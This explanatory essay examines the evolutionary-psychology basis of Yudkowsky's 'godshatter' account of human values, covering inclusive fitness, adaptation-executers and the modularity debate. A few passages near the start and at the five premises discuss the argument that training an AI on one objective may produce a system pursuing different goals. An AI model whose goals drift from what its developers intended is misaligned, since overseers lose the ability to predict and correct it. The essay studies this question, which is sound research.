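# The evolutionary psychology behind the "godshatter" account of human values

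## The godshatter essay and the biology it assumes

"Godshatter" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for the many separate desires that humans have, such as those for food, sex, status, company and music. He used it in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), a short essay about why natural selection produced these desires rather than a single desire to spread one's genes. Natural selection works by a single standard, in that genes that leave more copies of themselves become more common. Yet people use contraception, eat chocolate, and for nearly all of their history had no idea that they had genes. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used Yudkowsky's explanation of this mismatch to argue that, if selecting for one thing produced minds that want other things, training an AI on one objective might do the same.

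Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2001 and works there as a research fellow. According to Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, his main concern is how to build an AI that is friendly to humans and stays so. He is not a biologist, and for his biology he drew on evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, and above all on the version developed by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Tooby and Cosmides were married, and together they founded the Center for Evolutionary Psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their edited volume *The Adapted Mind* (1992) surveyed what was then a new field, according to UC Santa Barbara's page on Leda Cosmides. When Tooby died in November 2023, UC Santa Barbara (2023) credited the pair with "creating the modern framework for evolutionary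 psychology".

The word "godshatter" comes from science fiction. In a glossary for the fictional universe Orion's Arm, Kazlev (2001) credits the concept to the novelist Vernor Vinge and describes it as the fragments that remain of a lesser mind after a godlike intelligence withdraws from it. In Yudkowsky's essay, the god is evolution and the fragments are human desires.

### Selection, relatedness and adaptation

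Natural selection happens whenever inherited differences between organisms affect how many offspring they leave. Cosmides and Tooby (1993) illustrate this in *Evolutionary Psychology*, a primer based on their lecture notes. In their example, some ancestral humans had brain circuits that made dung smell sweet. They ate it, caught diseases, had less energy for finding food and mates, and left fewer children than neighbours who found it disgusting. Because children tend to inherit their parents' circuits, each generation held fewer dung-eaters than the last, until there were none. This process required no planning or knowledge of germs. Survival matters only as a means to leaving offspring, so a circuit that makes mothers risk death to save their children can become common even though it shortens lives, if its bearers leave more offspring on average.

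A gene can also spread through its carrier's relatives, who may carry copies of it. In 1964, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out a measure that includes this effect and called it inclusive fitness. It counts the offspring an individual produces by its own efforts, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its actions, which count for less the more distant the relative.

Yudkowsky's example is a sister, whose relatedness is one half. That figure is not the share of DNA that two sisters have in common, which is far higher; by his count even chimpanzees share 95% of human genes. A gene that everyone already has cannot become any more common, so only the variants that differ between people matter. Take a rare variant that one woman carries. She got it from one of her parents, and that parent had an even chance of passing the same variant to her sister. Hence one half.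 Hamilton's rule then gives the condition under which a variant for helping relatives spreads:

$$rb > c$$

Here $r$ is the relatedness, $b$ the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and $c$ the number the helper gives up. With $r = 1/2$, a variant that leaves its bearer with one fewer child spreads only if it gives her sister more than two extra children. People had been helping their sisters for a very long time before anyone wrote the rule down, and the essay emphasizes that delay.

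An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors or their relatives reproduce. A by-product, or "spandrel", is a side effect of other traits, and selection never favoured it for its own sake. Cosmides and Tooby give the whiteness of bone as an example. Humans' fine sense of balance is an adaptation for walking on two legs, and the ability to skateboard is a by-product of it. Cosmides and Tooby also class writing as a by-product, made possible by the mechanisms for learning to speak. Other traits are noise, produced by chance. They are impatient with the charge that evolutionary psychologists think every trait has a function. By their test, an adaptation must have many features specialised for solving one problem, too many to be luck, and must not be better explained as a by-product of something else. Critics disagree largely about how many human motives would pass this test.

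The ancestral environment of an adaptation is the set of recurring conditions under which selection shaped it. Cosmides and Tooby insist that each adaptation has its own, and that the term does not refer to a place or time, such as the African savannah of popular accounts. The vertebrate eye's ancestral environment includes the qualities of daylight, which stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years. The ancestral environment of whatever leads human fathers to provide for their children seems to go back only about two million years. When conditions change, an adaptation can become harmful. For example, a sweet tooth was useful where vitamin-rich fruit was scarce, but it is a liability on a street full of fast-food restaurants.

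### What "Thou Art Godshatter" argues

The essay, which the archive site GreaterWrong (2007) dates to 13 November 2007, opens by observing that no one had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Given the date of Hamilton's work, Yudkowsky could have chosen a later cutoff. Human brains also don't behave as if they had the concept implicitly. People feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and sexual pleasure doesn't depend on whether conception is possible.

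For contrast, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that cares only about inclusive fitness. It would have sex only to reproduce. It would eat because it had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would stop eating sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. Such a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden on the family, and would then kill herself.

Yudkowsky reports the common objection that a creature whose only goal was to reproduce would starve without a separate drive to eat. He replies that an agent that wants to reproduce, and knows that starving would prevent it, will eat. Similarly, an agent that knows how often aimless inquiry is useful will inquire without a separate drive for curiosity. So in principle, knowledge in the service of a single goal could accomplish everything that inborn drives do. The argument depends on this step, because if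 separate drives were the best possible design for a reproducing animal, there would be no mismatch to explain.

His explanation is about the order in which things evolved. In a companion post from the day before, *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007), Yudkowsky traces how a nut helps a squirrel produce offspring. The squirrel digests the nut, stores some of it as fat, burns the fat through the winter, survives, mates in spring, and only then fathers young. No squirrel can follow that chain. The best planning he knows of in another species comes from Döhl's 1970 experiment with chimpanzees. Döhl locked food in a transparent box, put its key in a second transparent box, put that box's key in a third, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five boxes led to no food. Chimpanzees offered the two starting keys could learn to pick the right one, which is impressive but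 still far short of connecting a meal to grandchildren.

Animals learn by reinforcement, repeating the kinds of behaviour that brought a reward before. To learn what to eat, an animal needs a sensor that detects calories, a way to group similar tastes, and a process that strengthens the impulse to eat whatever tasted like the last good meal. Reproduction would be useless as a reward because it comes too late. A bird that waited to see which wing movements led to more eggs would never learn to fly. Selection therefore favoured brains with rewards that come soon after the behaviour and that, over many generations, correlated with having descendants. The animal learns where to find calories without knowing that calories lead to offspring. That link is implicit in its brain's wiring, because ancestors with that wiring left more young.

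Yudkowsky lists other rewards of the same sort: building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, discovering important truths, forming alliances, arguing persuasively, and having sex. He doesn't give evidence for each one. Inborn rewards for calories and sex are safe to assume, but a separate one for arguing persuasively is more speculative.

By the time human ancestors could reason about consequences across many areas of life, the rewards were already in place, and they used planning to get more of them. Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack" compared with building a fitness-maximizer from scratch. A human engineer who had just invented a planner would have thrown out the old reward system, written in the one goal that mattered, and recorded that fatty food and sex usually serve it. Selection cannot redesign a whole system at once. Cosmides and Tooby describe it as hill-climbing,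 in which slightly better designs replace existing ones. Yudkowsky compares the result to the human retina, which no engineer would have built back to front. He offers this evolutionary story as a plausible account and does not try to support it with fossils or brain scans.

Yudkowsky does not think this outcome has to last forever. He suggests that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might turn them into true fitness-maximizers, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. His claim is about how far selection has got from where it started. He writes, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire", where a utility function is a formal statement of what an agent wants. He is glad of the result, and admits that the tastes he judges it by, for novelty, complexity and challenge, are shards too.

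### Five premises

The essay never mentions AI. The argument people now build on it has five premises. The first four are about humans, and the fifth extends the conclusion to machines.

1. Selection favours genes by one criterion, inclusive fitness.
2. Selection does not install that criterion as a goal. It builds mechanisms that respond to cues which went with fitness in ancestral environments.
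3. These mechanisms are many and specialised, so human motives are many.
4. General reasoning, once it evolved, served the motives already there.
5. Training an AI resembles selection in the relevant respect.

The first two are enough to explain why people do not set out to spread their genes. Evolutionary psychologists summarize them by saying that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, remembering Tooby in Nautilus' *Psychology Lost a Great Mind*, prefers "ancestral-fitness-cue-maximizers". He argues that people seek sweets, sex and revenge because these were once associated with energy, reproduction and deterrence.

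Premise 3 is a bolder claim than premises 1 and 2. A brain with two or three inborn rewards would satisfy those two premises, but it would not obviously be godshatter. The Tooby and Cosmides program posits many more mechanisms. David Buller, a philosopher and critic of the program, summarises it as holding that the mind consists of "hundreds or thousands" of special-purpose devices, each an adaptation to a specific problem. Premise 4 addresses the worry that a creature clever enough to plan might have replaced its old motives with something more coherent.

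Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state premise 5 explicitly in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that modern AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Their argument does not rest entirely on this analogy, because they expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, even one without a direct counterpart in biology.

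The three most relevant criticisms come from within the study of human nature, and they apply to different premises. Critics who think that many mental traits are by-products reject premise 2. If a motive is a side effect, selection did not build it to track any cue, and it need never have benefited fitness. The love of music, which is on Yudkowsky's list, is an obvious candidate. If enough motives are by-products, that also weakens premise 3, because a long list of motives would no longer imply a long list of mechanisms.

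Critics who stress development and learning dispute premise 3 directly. Experience shapes much of the brain's structure, and an ability that is specialised in an adult need not have been specialised at birth. In one version of this view, a few simple rewards and a powerful general-purpose learning process produce the whole variety of adult values. That would also put premise 4 in doubt, because learning would create motives as well as serve them.

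The cultural criticism also bears on premises 3 and 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* attributes to the program the view that evolved modules "ultimately trump any individual, cultural or societal differences". Researchers in cultural evolution reply that people acquire many of their desires from others, and that beliefs and norms undergo their own variation and selection. On that view, some strong human motives come from a process that premises 1 and 2 do not describe.

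None of the three addresses premise 1, and none is about AI. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, uses the comparison with evolution to dispute premise 5. It argues that developers would keep selecting for the same property, so to the extent that the analogy with evolution holds, an AI should be much more likely to do what its makers selected it for.

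## Organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers

The idea that people run inherited mechanisms rather than pursue fitness came out of a dispute among researchers who all accepted Darwin's theory. In the 1970s and 1980s, a loose group of anthropologists and biologists, including Richard Alexander, Paul Turke, Laura Betzig, Austin Hughes and Robin Dunbar, looked for fitness-maximizing in present-day behaviour. For example, they would ask whether people who followed a marriage custom had more surviving children than they would have had otherwise. If so, they thought they had explained the custom. Hughes wrote that any biological explanation of widespread behaviours must be based on what they contribute to inclusive fitness "at the present time". Dunbar suggested that the variety of human societies might come from people following a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring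 you rear to maturity", in different circumstances.

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote both men as examples of a mistake and reply that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Their better-known wording is from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), a chapter in *The Adapted Mind*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers."

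### From past selection to present behaviour

They argue that an action's effect on an organism's fitness now cannot be the reason the organism is disposed to do it. An organism has its genes from conception, before it meets the world it will live in, and selection acting today can change only later generations.

Suppose Susan salts her eggs. A researcher who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers will ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask whether humans have an evolved mechanism for liking salt, how it works, and how it suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. If there is such a mechanism, Susan salts her eggs because she inherited the genes that build it and has a salt shaker on her table. Those genes spread to everyone because ancestors who liked salt got enough of it and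 left more offspring. This explanation doesn't depend on whether this morning's salt will help her have children.

Unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism against incest. Inbreeding produces less healthy offspring, and among ancestral foragers the children one grew up with were usually siblings. Selection therefore favoured a mechanism in which closeness in early childhood serves as a cue of kinship and dampens later desire. Kibbutz children had the same closeness without being related, so the mechanism dampened their desire even though avoiding healthy, available partners did nothing for their fitness. A researcher who assumes that behaviour maximizes present fitness would have to look for a hidden benefit. Tooby and Cosmides show how easily one can be invented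 by suggesting that strangers might be better mates because they are easier to deceive.

Even so, modern behaviour is not necessarily bad for fitness on the whole. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the human population grew from five million to five billion in ten thousand years. They credit better food production and public health with most or all of that growth. Great success in these two areas could hide the misfiring of many mechanisms in others, so they want researchers to study one mechanism at a time.

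Yudkowsky adopted both the phrase and the argument. His post *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* appeared on 11 November 2007, two days before the godshatter essay, according to a rerun of the post on the forum LessWrong. He compares an organism to a screwdriver. The designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so a Phillips screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Evolution has no mind to hold a purpose. Taste buds exist because many generations of ancestors liked sugar, ate fruit and reproduced. In a rich country today, he writes, the same liking can lead people to eat chocolate, gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children.

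Yudkowsky also warns against saying that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band. People inherit evolved mechanisms, and the behaviour these produce depends on the circumstances they operate in now. Nobody asks what would have worked for their ancestors, and much of what people do today, such as eating chocolate, had no ancestral counterpart.

### Why counting children reveals so little

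The anthropologist Donald Symons, a colleague of Tooby and Cosmides at Santa Barbara, had been criticising this kind of research since the late 1980s. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), Symons distinguishes two concepts that his opponents conflated. An adaptation is a trait shaped by past selection, whereas a trait is adaptive if it raises fitness now. Because a trait can be either one without the other, Symons argues that measuring adaptiveness is a poor way to find adaptations.

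Fever is his clearest example. Suppose fever evolved to fight infection. The people with the highest fevers will tend to be the sickest, and they may well have fewer children than people who never fell ill. Anyone who correlated fever with number of children would conclude that fever is harmful, when it is a defence. Such correlations can also suggest an adaptation that doesn't exist. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but that doesn't mean selection built a mechanism for detecting trucks.

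Turke had drawn a similar inference from Napoleon Chagnon's fieldwork among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Chagnon reported that men who had killed had more children, on average, than men of the same age who had not. Turke read this as evidence that striving for a reputation for fierceness is an adaptation that develops under certain conditions. Symons replies that too many different psychological mechanisms could produce the same correlation. Men might copy whoever is successful, or pursue whatever their culture admires, and in that society both lead to violence. If the correlation had not appeared, nobody would have concluded that humans cannot learn from successful neighbours.

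If a correlation with fitness cannot establish an adaptation, neither can behavior that lowers fitness. Symons describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half of whose men and a third of whose women smoke. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back for enough tobacco and cannabis to last half a day. Smoking ruins their health, and the men who smoke heavily are poorer, which makes it harder for them to find wives. This is good evidence against fitness-maximizing, but it doesn't show which mechanism the drugs exploit or whether selection built that mechanism for a particular purpose. Researchers have to make the case for premise 2, that human motives respond to cues that correlated with fitness in the past, one motive at a time.

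### Whether fitness could be a goal at all

Yudkowsky and the Santa Barbara group both hold that no human is born wanting to spread genes, though they disagree about why. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people have more immediate inborn goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but write that a goal like maximizing fitness is probably "impossible to instantiate in any computational system".

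One of their arguments concerns cues. Any rule for making decisions has to use some sign of which action will turn out well. In the environments where humans evolved, "we grew up together" was a sign of "we are siblings", and on the kibbutz it was not. Tooby and Cosmides ask what would happen to a rule that had to work in every possible environment. For any cue that goes with a good outcome in one environment, there is another environment where it goes with a bad one. Taken over all of them,

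$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{outcome})$$

so that the cue carries no information, and an agent that relied on it could do no better than act at random. A rule works only if it already reflects something about the world in which it operates.

This is right, but it proves less than they want. It rules out an agent that succeeds at maximizing fitness everywhere, but not one that has fitness as its goal and pursues it with ordinary, fallible knowledge of one world. The same reasoning would rule out a device that kept itself warm in every conceivable universe, yet they list staying warm among people's goals.

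Their better argument is that people lack the feedback they would need to maximize fitness. People can feel cold, but they cannot feel, when making a choice, how many descendants it will leave. Turke, following Alexander, had suggested that consciousness solves this problem because people can imagine how a social situation will play out and choose the most advantageous course. Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning is an evolved ability and that it has let humans live in many new habitats. But they argue that a planner has to judge imagined futures by cues that went along with fitness in the past. People can therefore plan cleverly to obtain the cue alone. Saccharin provides the taste of sugar without the calories, and pornography provides the sight of a willing partner without the partner. Their 1990 paper thus already contains premise 4 of the godshatter argument, that reasoning served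 existing motives.

Symons, borrowing a comparison from Turke, writes that a mind built on Dunbar's single rule would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win". That program would certainly lose. But a program that plays well also contains the goal, since its code defines checkmate and everything else in it serves to achieve checkmate. The comparison shows that a goal is useless without a great deal of knowledge about how to reach it, but not that a mind could not have the goal.

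Yudkowsky concedes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that an agent that set out to maximize its fitness without detailed knowledge of things like reciprocal altruism would "fall flat on its face". But he argues that the genes could in principle have supplied that knowledge too, as a library of explicit strategies. He thinks a creature born with both the goal and the knowledge is possible, but that evolution was too clumsy to produce one.

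Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about whether a mind could pursue inclusive fitness at all. A man who read Hamilton, adopted fitness as his goal and donated sperm at every clinic that accepted him would be using a human brain to pursue something close to it, so the claim about "any computational system" is too strong. But an adult who learns the goal from a book can draw on language, education and a century of biology. A genome would have to build the abstract concept into an infant's brain without that help, and Yudkowsky asserts that this is possible without sketching how. A creature born with this goal is conceivable, but nobody has shown that evolution or anyone else could build one from DNA.

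Premise 2 holds for humans under either explanation, but the explanations have different implications for other designers. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, the obstacle is the goal itself. Even a designer with perfect foresight could not make a creature that wants fitness, though the same designer might easily instill a goal that gives quick and visible feedback. If Yudkowsky is right, the obstacle is evolution, which cannot look ahead, cannot rewrite a brain wholesale and had to begin with animals that could not reason. A designer without those limits might succeed where evolution failed. This is a little awkward for the pessimistic use of the godshatter story, because its author chose the explanation that gives designers more chance of success. To apply the story to AI, he has to argue separately that the people who train AI systems share enough of evolution's limits.

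### Organisms that behave as if they maximize

The anthropologists who disagreed with Tooby and Cosmides deserve a better hearing than they got from them. Tooby and Cosmides describe the opposing view as one in which a creature instantly reshapes itself to suit every new circumstance, but they admit that no one would endorse the view in those terms. They also acknowledge that nearly everyone in the field uses both sets of ideas at times.

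Human behavioural ecologists, as this school came to be called, make the more modest assumption that selection has usually produced something close to the best available behaviour. On this view, a researcher can learn a lot by asking what the best behaviour would be, without knowing the genes or psychology behind it. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit, and it often works. Foraging animals, for instance, come close to following an optimal rule for giving up on a patch of food, which is to leave when the rate of return there falls to the average for the surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides cite the same result and object only to treating it as an explanation when it still needs to be explained.

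Alexander granted that human culture does not precisely track the interests of the genes, but said that historically it had done so more closely than anyone would have guessed. Turke added that behaviour which looks foolish may be the best of the options a person actually had. This is a fair caution, but it is dangerous as a research method because an ingenious researcher can nearly always find one more constraint that makes a foolish choice look wise.

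Grafen also tried to give the "as if" a mathematical footing. He began from an equation of George Price's for how the frequency of a gene changes under selection. If $w_i$ is the fitness of individual $i$, $p_i$ the frequency of the gene within that individual, and bars mark population averages, then with fair inheritance

$$\Delta \bar{p} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, p_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

A gene spreads to the extent that its carriers have above-average fitness. Grafen then compared this with an agent choosing the best strategy from a set. If every individual already does as well as any available strategy would allow, the covariance between carrying a gene and fitness is zero for every gene, and no new variant from that set would spread. He also argued the converse, that if the covariance is zero for every gene and no new variant would spread, each individual must be acting optimally, so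 the population looks like a population of maximizers.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha defends this way of talking on the condition that the organism's traits evolved to serve the same end, though this condition can fail. Tooby and Cosmides had raised a related difficulty in 1990. Genes that pass only through mothers, or that sit on the X chromosome, do not all benefit from the same behaviour, so there is no single quantity whose increase benefits every gene in a body.

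Even where the condition holds, Grafen's result concerns organisms in the environment where selection acted on the strategies that mutation produced. It doesn't predict that organisms will keep doing what is best for their fitness when the environment changes, so it is consistent with premise 2.

A simpler objection is that the contrast between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness is false. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, but it was also trying to win, in any useful sense of the phrase. It was both an executer, which describes how it worked, and a maximizer, which describes what the work was for. Organisms may likewise maximize the fitness they can expect, given the information their ancestors passed down.

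As long as conditions stay the same, both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and arguing about which is true would be pointless. They predict different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose the organisers of Deep Blue's match had announced that from now on the player who loses all his pieces wins. Deep Blue would have kept guarding its queen, while a player who wanted to win and had heard the announcement would have started giving pieces away. People know how they could increase their fitness, but few of them act on it. Symons notes that couples in industrial countries know they could have many more children, because they know similar couples who do, yet very few follow the example. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Hutterites of North America, who averaged more than ten children per family without attracting imitators or even much interest. One can still say that a woman on the pill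 is maximizing her "expected" fitness, but that expectation contradicts her own beliefs, and it's hard to think of any behaviour the description would exclude.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. This version of the claim doesn't depend on choosing between levels of description. The post calls it "hopefully uncontroversial", though its author had been getting a lot of pushback.

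### Status, sex and children

Of the motives on Yudkowsky's list, the desire for status should show the difference between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness most clearly. High-ranking males have more offspring in most social species, and so do richer men in many traditional human societies. In rich industrial countries the pattern seemed to have vanished or even reversed, which the demographer Daniel Vining called the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology in 1986.

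In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) measured social status, number of children fathered and frequency of sex in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Status had no correlation with number of children, even though he used a more reliable measure of male fertility than earlier researchers had. He then estimated each man's potential fertility, which is roughly the number of conceptions expected from his sexual activity if nothing prevented them. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility (a correlation of nearly 0.8). Pérusse concluded that status would still bring men more children without contraception and monogamy.

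An adaptation-executer would produce this pattern. Men still strive for status and gain sexual success from it, but that success no longer leads to the children it once did. A fitness-maximizer with so many opportunities would have used them to have children. Still, 62% is the top of the range that Pérusse reports. The estimate also depends on how accurately men describe their sex lives, and it is too high if successful men exaggerate more than others do. Nor does the correlation show that the desire for status is itself an adaptation. Men might learn to want status because they see what it brings, which is the kind of alternative Symons raised against Turke. Pérusse offered the result as proof that reproductive data are useful for studying adaptation, but it supports the critics of that view at least as much.

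Later work has made it less certain that status and number of children are unrelated. According to *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* (2016), researchers including Tooby and Cosmides had used the negative association between wealth and fertility as evidence that humans are maladapted to industrial life. That association depends on who is counted and how. In an American sample of 12,084, the correlation was almost zero. Other researchers, who counted biological children and looked at men separately, found that men with higher incomes have somewhat more children, partly because they are more likely to start a second family.

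If a negative correlation between wealth and number of children supports the executer view, a positive one counts against it, at least a little. Better evidence for the view is that even a rich man with slightly more children than a poor man has far fewer than he knows he could afford. The behavioural ecologists' strongest reply is that having fewer, better-provided children might leave more descendants in the long run. To test that, researchers have to count grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

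Another explanation came from Turke himself, who suggested that prosperous women who live far from their relatives may feel poor, because the mechanism by which they judge their resources responds to how many kin are nearby rather than to how much money they have. Turke was one of the people Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against, but they called this hypothesis promising, and it is the same kind of explanation they favored.

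## The argument that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms

People could be adaptation-executers and still have only a few motives, so the godshatter account also needs premise 3, that humans have many motives because many mechanisms produce them.

Tooby and Cosmides believed that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms. In their 1992 chapter, they tell psychologists to expect "a complex pluralism of mechanisms" rather than a few general laws like those of physics, because selection keeps whatever modification works, however untidy the result. Their later chapter, *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, lists circuits for friendship, incest avoidance, coalitions, landscape preference, status, number, aggression and "hundreds of other functions". They ran experiments on a few of these, but their case for the general claim is mostly theoretical. They argue that a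 mind made only of general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept human ancestors alive.

### Two meanings of "module"

A specialised mental mechanism is usually called a "module", and much of the dispute about Tooby and Cosmides arises because the word has two meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the narrower one in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features of a module in Fodor's sense. Such a module handles one narrow class of inputs, starts working whether or not the person wants it to, and finishes within about half a second. Its intermediate steps are not accessible to consciousness, and its output is fairly simple. It occupies fixed brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule.

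The ninth feature, and for Fodor the essential one, is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system can't use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

Fodor thought that perception and language relied on specialised mechanisms and that reasoning did not. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant. A fact about botany could bear on a question in astronomy, if someone saw the connection.

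Evolutionary psychologists mean something looser by "module". Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module by its functional specialisation, meaning that selection shaped it to do a particular job. Because a module handles information in a special way, it accepts only certain inputs. For example, a system that judges how many objects are present needs a scene that vision has already divided into objects. But a module in this sense can be slow and deliberate, and it can draw on information from across the mind. They compare modules to organs such as skin, the liver and the aorta, which no single list of features covers, although each is specialised for what it does.

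Critics who showed that some mental ability was slow, or open to outside knowledge, refuted only the claim that it was a module of Fodor's kind. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, attribute nearly the whole dispute to a confusion between levels at which one can describe a mind. At the intentional level, a person sees, wants and decides. The functional level contains only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the person is the result of all of them working together. Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Fodor's encapsulation makes sense at the intentional level because it means being cut off from what the person knows. At the functional level, no mechanism has access to everything, so mechanisms can't be divided into sealed and unsealed ones. They recommend that evolutionary psychologists drop the word "modularity" and write about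 functional mechanisms.

Their diagnosis explains why each side thought the other was being absurd, but it saves the claim by making it almost empty. Pietraszewski and Wertz call massive modularity, the thesis that the whole mind consists of modules, "boringly axiomatic" at the functional level. Anyone who accepts natural selection must agree that the mind consists of evolved functions, their by-products and noise. They add that it makes little sense to ask how many mechanisms there are. The digestive system is one mechanism, the small intestine is another, and so are the tiny projections that line it. But because the axiom is true of every evolved brain, we cannot use it to determine whether humans have hundreds of inborn motives or three inborn motives and a powerful ability to learn, and Premise 3 depends on which is true.

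Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, also argues that the dispute was more than a muddle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that most defenders of massive modularity have meant that the mind's mechanisms are domain-specific as well as functionally specialised, with each working on one kind of subject matter, such as faces or food. Cosmides and Tooby set out to answer the real question of whether human minds are like that.

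### Success differs from one problem to another

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) first argue that specialisation is more efficient. When two problems have different solutions, they say, two specialised devices will usually do better than one compromise, and selection will favour the specialised devices. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle and stand up to look for a snake in the grass. With a single all-purpose alarm, listeners would not know which of these to do.

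Cosmides and Tooby then try to show that a purely general-purpose mind would have been impossible as well as inefficient. An animal that learns by trial and error needs some way to tell an error from a success, and they argue that no single test would work across all of life. An ancestral hunter-gatherer with only a general learning mechanism might work out that sex leads to offspring. If he then has sex at every opportunity, some of it will be with close relatives, which is bad for his fitness. If he learns this too and generalises by avoiding his relatives altogether, he makes a new mistake, because helping them spreads his genes. In trade, the error is giving something and getting nothing back, and near a hungry lion it is being eaten. They conclude that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are domains whose standards of success have no common measure.

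Their most quoted example is a woman who chooses her mate with the same taste preferences she uses to choose food, and who "would choose a very strange mate indeed". This is true, but it concerns only preferences, and they draw a conclusion about mental mechanisms in general. One way of learning can serve several preferences. A dog may use the same procedure to learn where its dinner appears and where other dogs gather, if it finds both food and company rewarding. The example shows that an animal needs more than one inborn standard of success, but not that it needs a separate device for learning, remembering or reasoning about each kind of thing.

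In a book published in 2000, Fodor proposed a single standard for thinking about any subject. As Barrett and Kurzban report his view, the function of human thinking is to arrive at true beliefs, so the same mechanism could learn about both snakes and spouses. Barrett and Kurzban reply that selection favours whatever helps fitness, which true beliefs do only some of the time. They also cite Steven Pinker's observation that people are poor at forming true beliefs in several areas. They are right about what selection favours, but false beliefs about snakes or spouses will usually harm the animal that holds them, and truth may be a good enough standard for most learning about facts.

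However, truth can't be a standard for wanting things. Someone could know everything about her brother and a stranger and still have no reason, from those facts alone, to desire one and not the other. Cosmides and Tooby's argument is strongest when applied to motivation, which they partly recognise. They include "any kind of information-processing problem that involves motivation" among the problems they think no general mechanism can solve, and they complain that psychologists have studied how people acquire knowledge at the expense of how people regulate action. Godshatter is a claim about desires, so this helps Yudkowsky more than an equally good argument about knowledge would.

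The argument from standards of success establishes only that there is more than one inborn standard. There could be a handful or hundreds, so the argument doesn't show how many desires to expect. That number depends on how one divides life into domains, and *Domains, Brains and Evolution* notes that psychologists seldom offer a principled definition of a domain. Feeding might be one domain, or fruit, meat and salt might be three. Some inborn signals also apply to many kinds of problem. An animal learns about thorns, fire, falls and rivals' bites through pain, and one could easily count these as four adaptive problems.

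### What one lifetime cannot teach

Animals could use fitness itself as a single standard for every domain if they had feedback about it, but they don't. Cosmides and Tooby's second argument is that a lifetime's experience can't make up for this, because many effects of actions on fitness show up only as averages over many lives. People don't need experience of a fatal snakebite to become wary of snakes, or a long-term study of inbreeding to find sex with a sibling distasteful. Cosmides and Tooby attribute these attitudes to selection, which acted on the consequences of such behaviour for millions of individuals over thousands of generations.

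Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with male mice in their chapter on intelligence. A male mouse often kills pups that are not his, which makes their mother fertile again sooner. His first mating starts a timer in his brain that counts off the days of a typical mouse pregnancy. He stops killing pups several days before any of his own could be born. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would first have to kill his own young, and even then he could not tell that they had been his.

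In humans, their main example is helping relatives, where the learner's teachers would mislead her. Suppose that a girl can give her full brother $B$ extra children at a cost of $C$ children of her own. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a disposition in her to help whenever

$$C < \tfrac{1}{2}B$$

Her brother's genes do best under a different rule. His own children count fully for him and hers count half, so selection favours him urging her to help whenever $\tfrac{1}{2}C < B$, or $C < 2B$. Their mother is equally related to both of them, so her genes do best when the girl helps whenever $C < B$. If the help would bring the brother two extra children, the girl's own genes would benefit only if she gave up less than one child. Her mother's genes would benefit if she gave up fewer than two, and her brother's if she gave up fewer than four. The people most likely to teach her how generous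 to be would therefore teach her to give too much, and she would never see a result that showed they were wrong.

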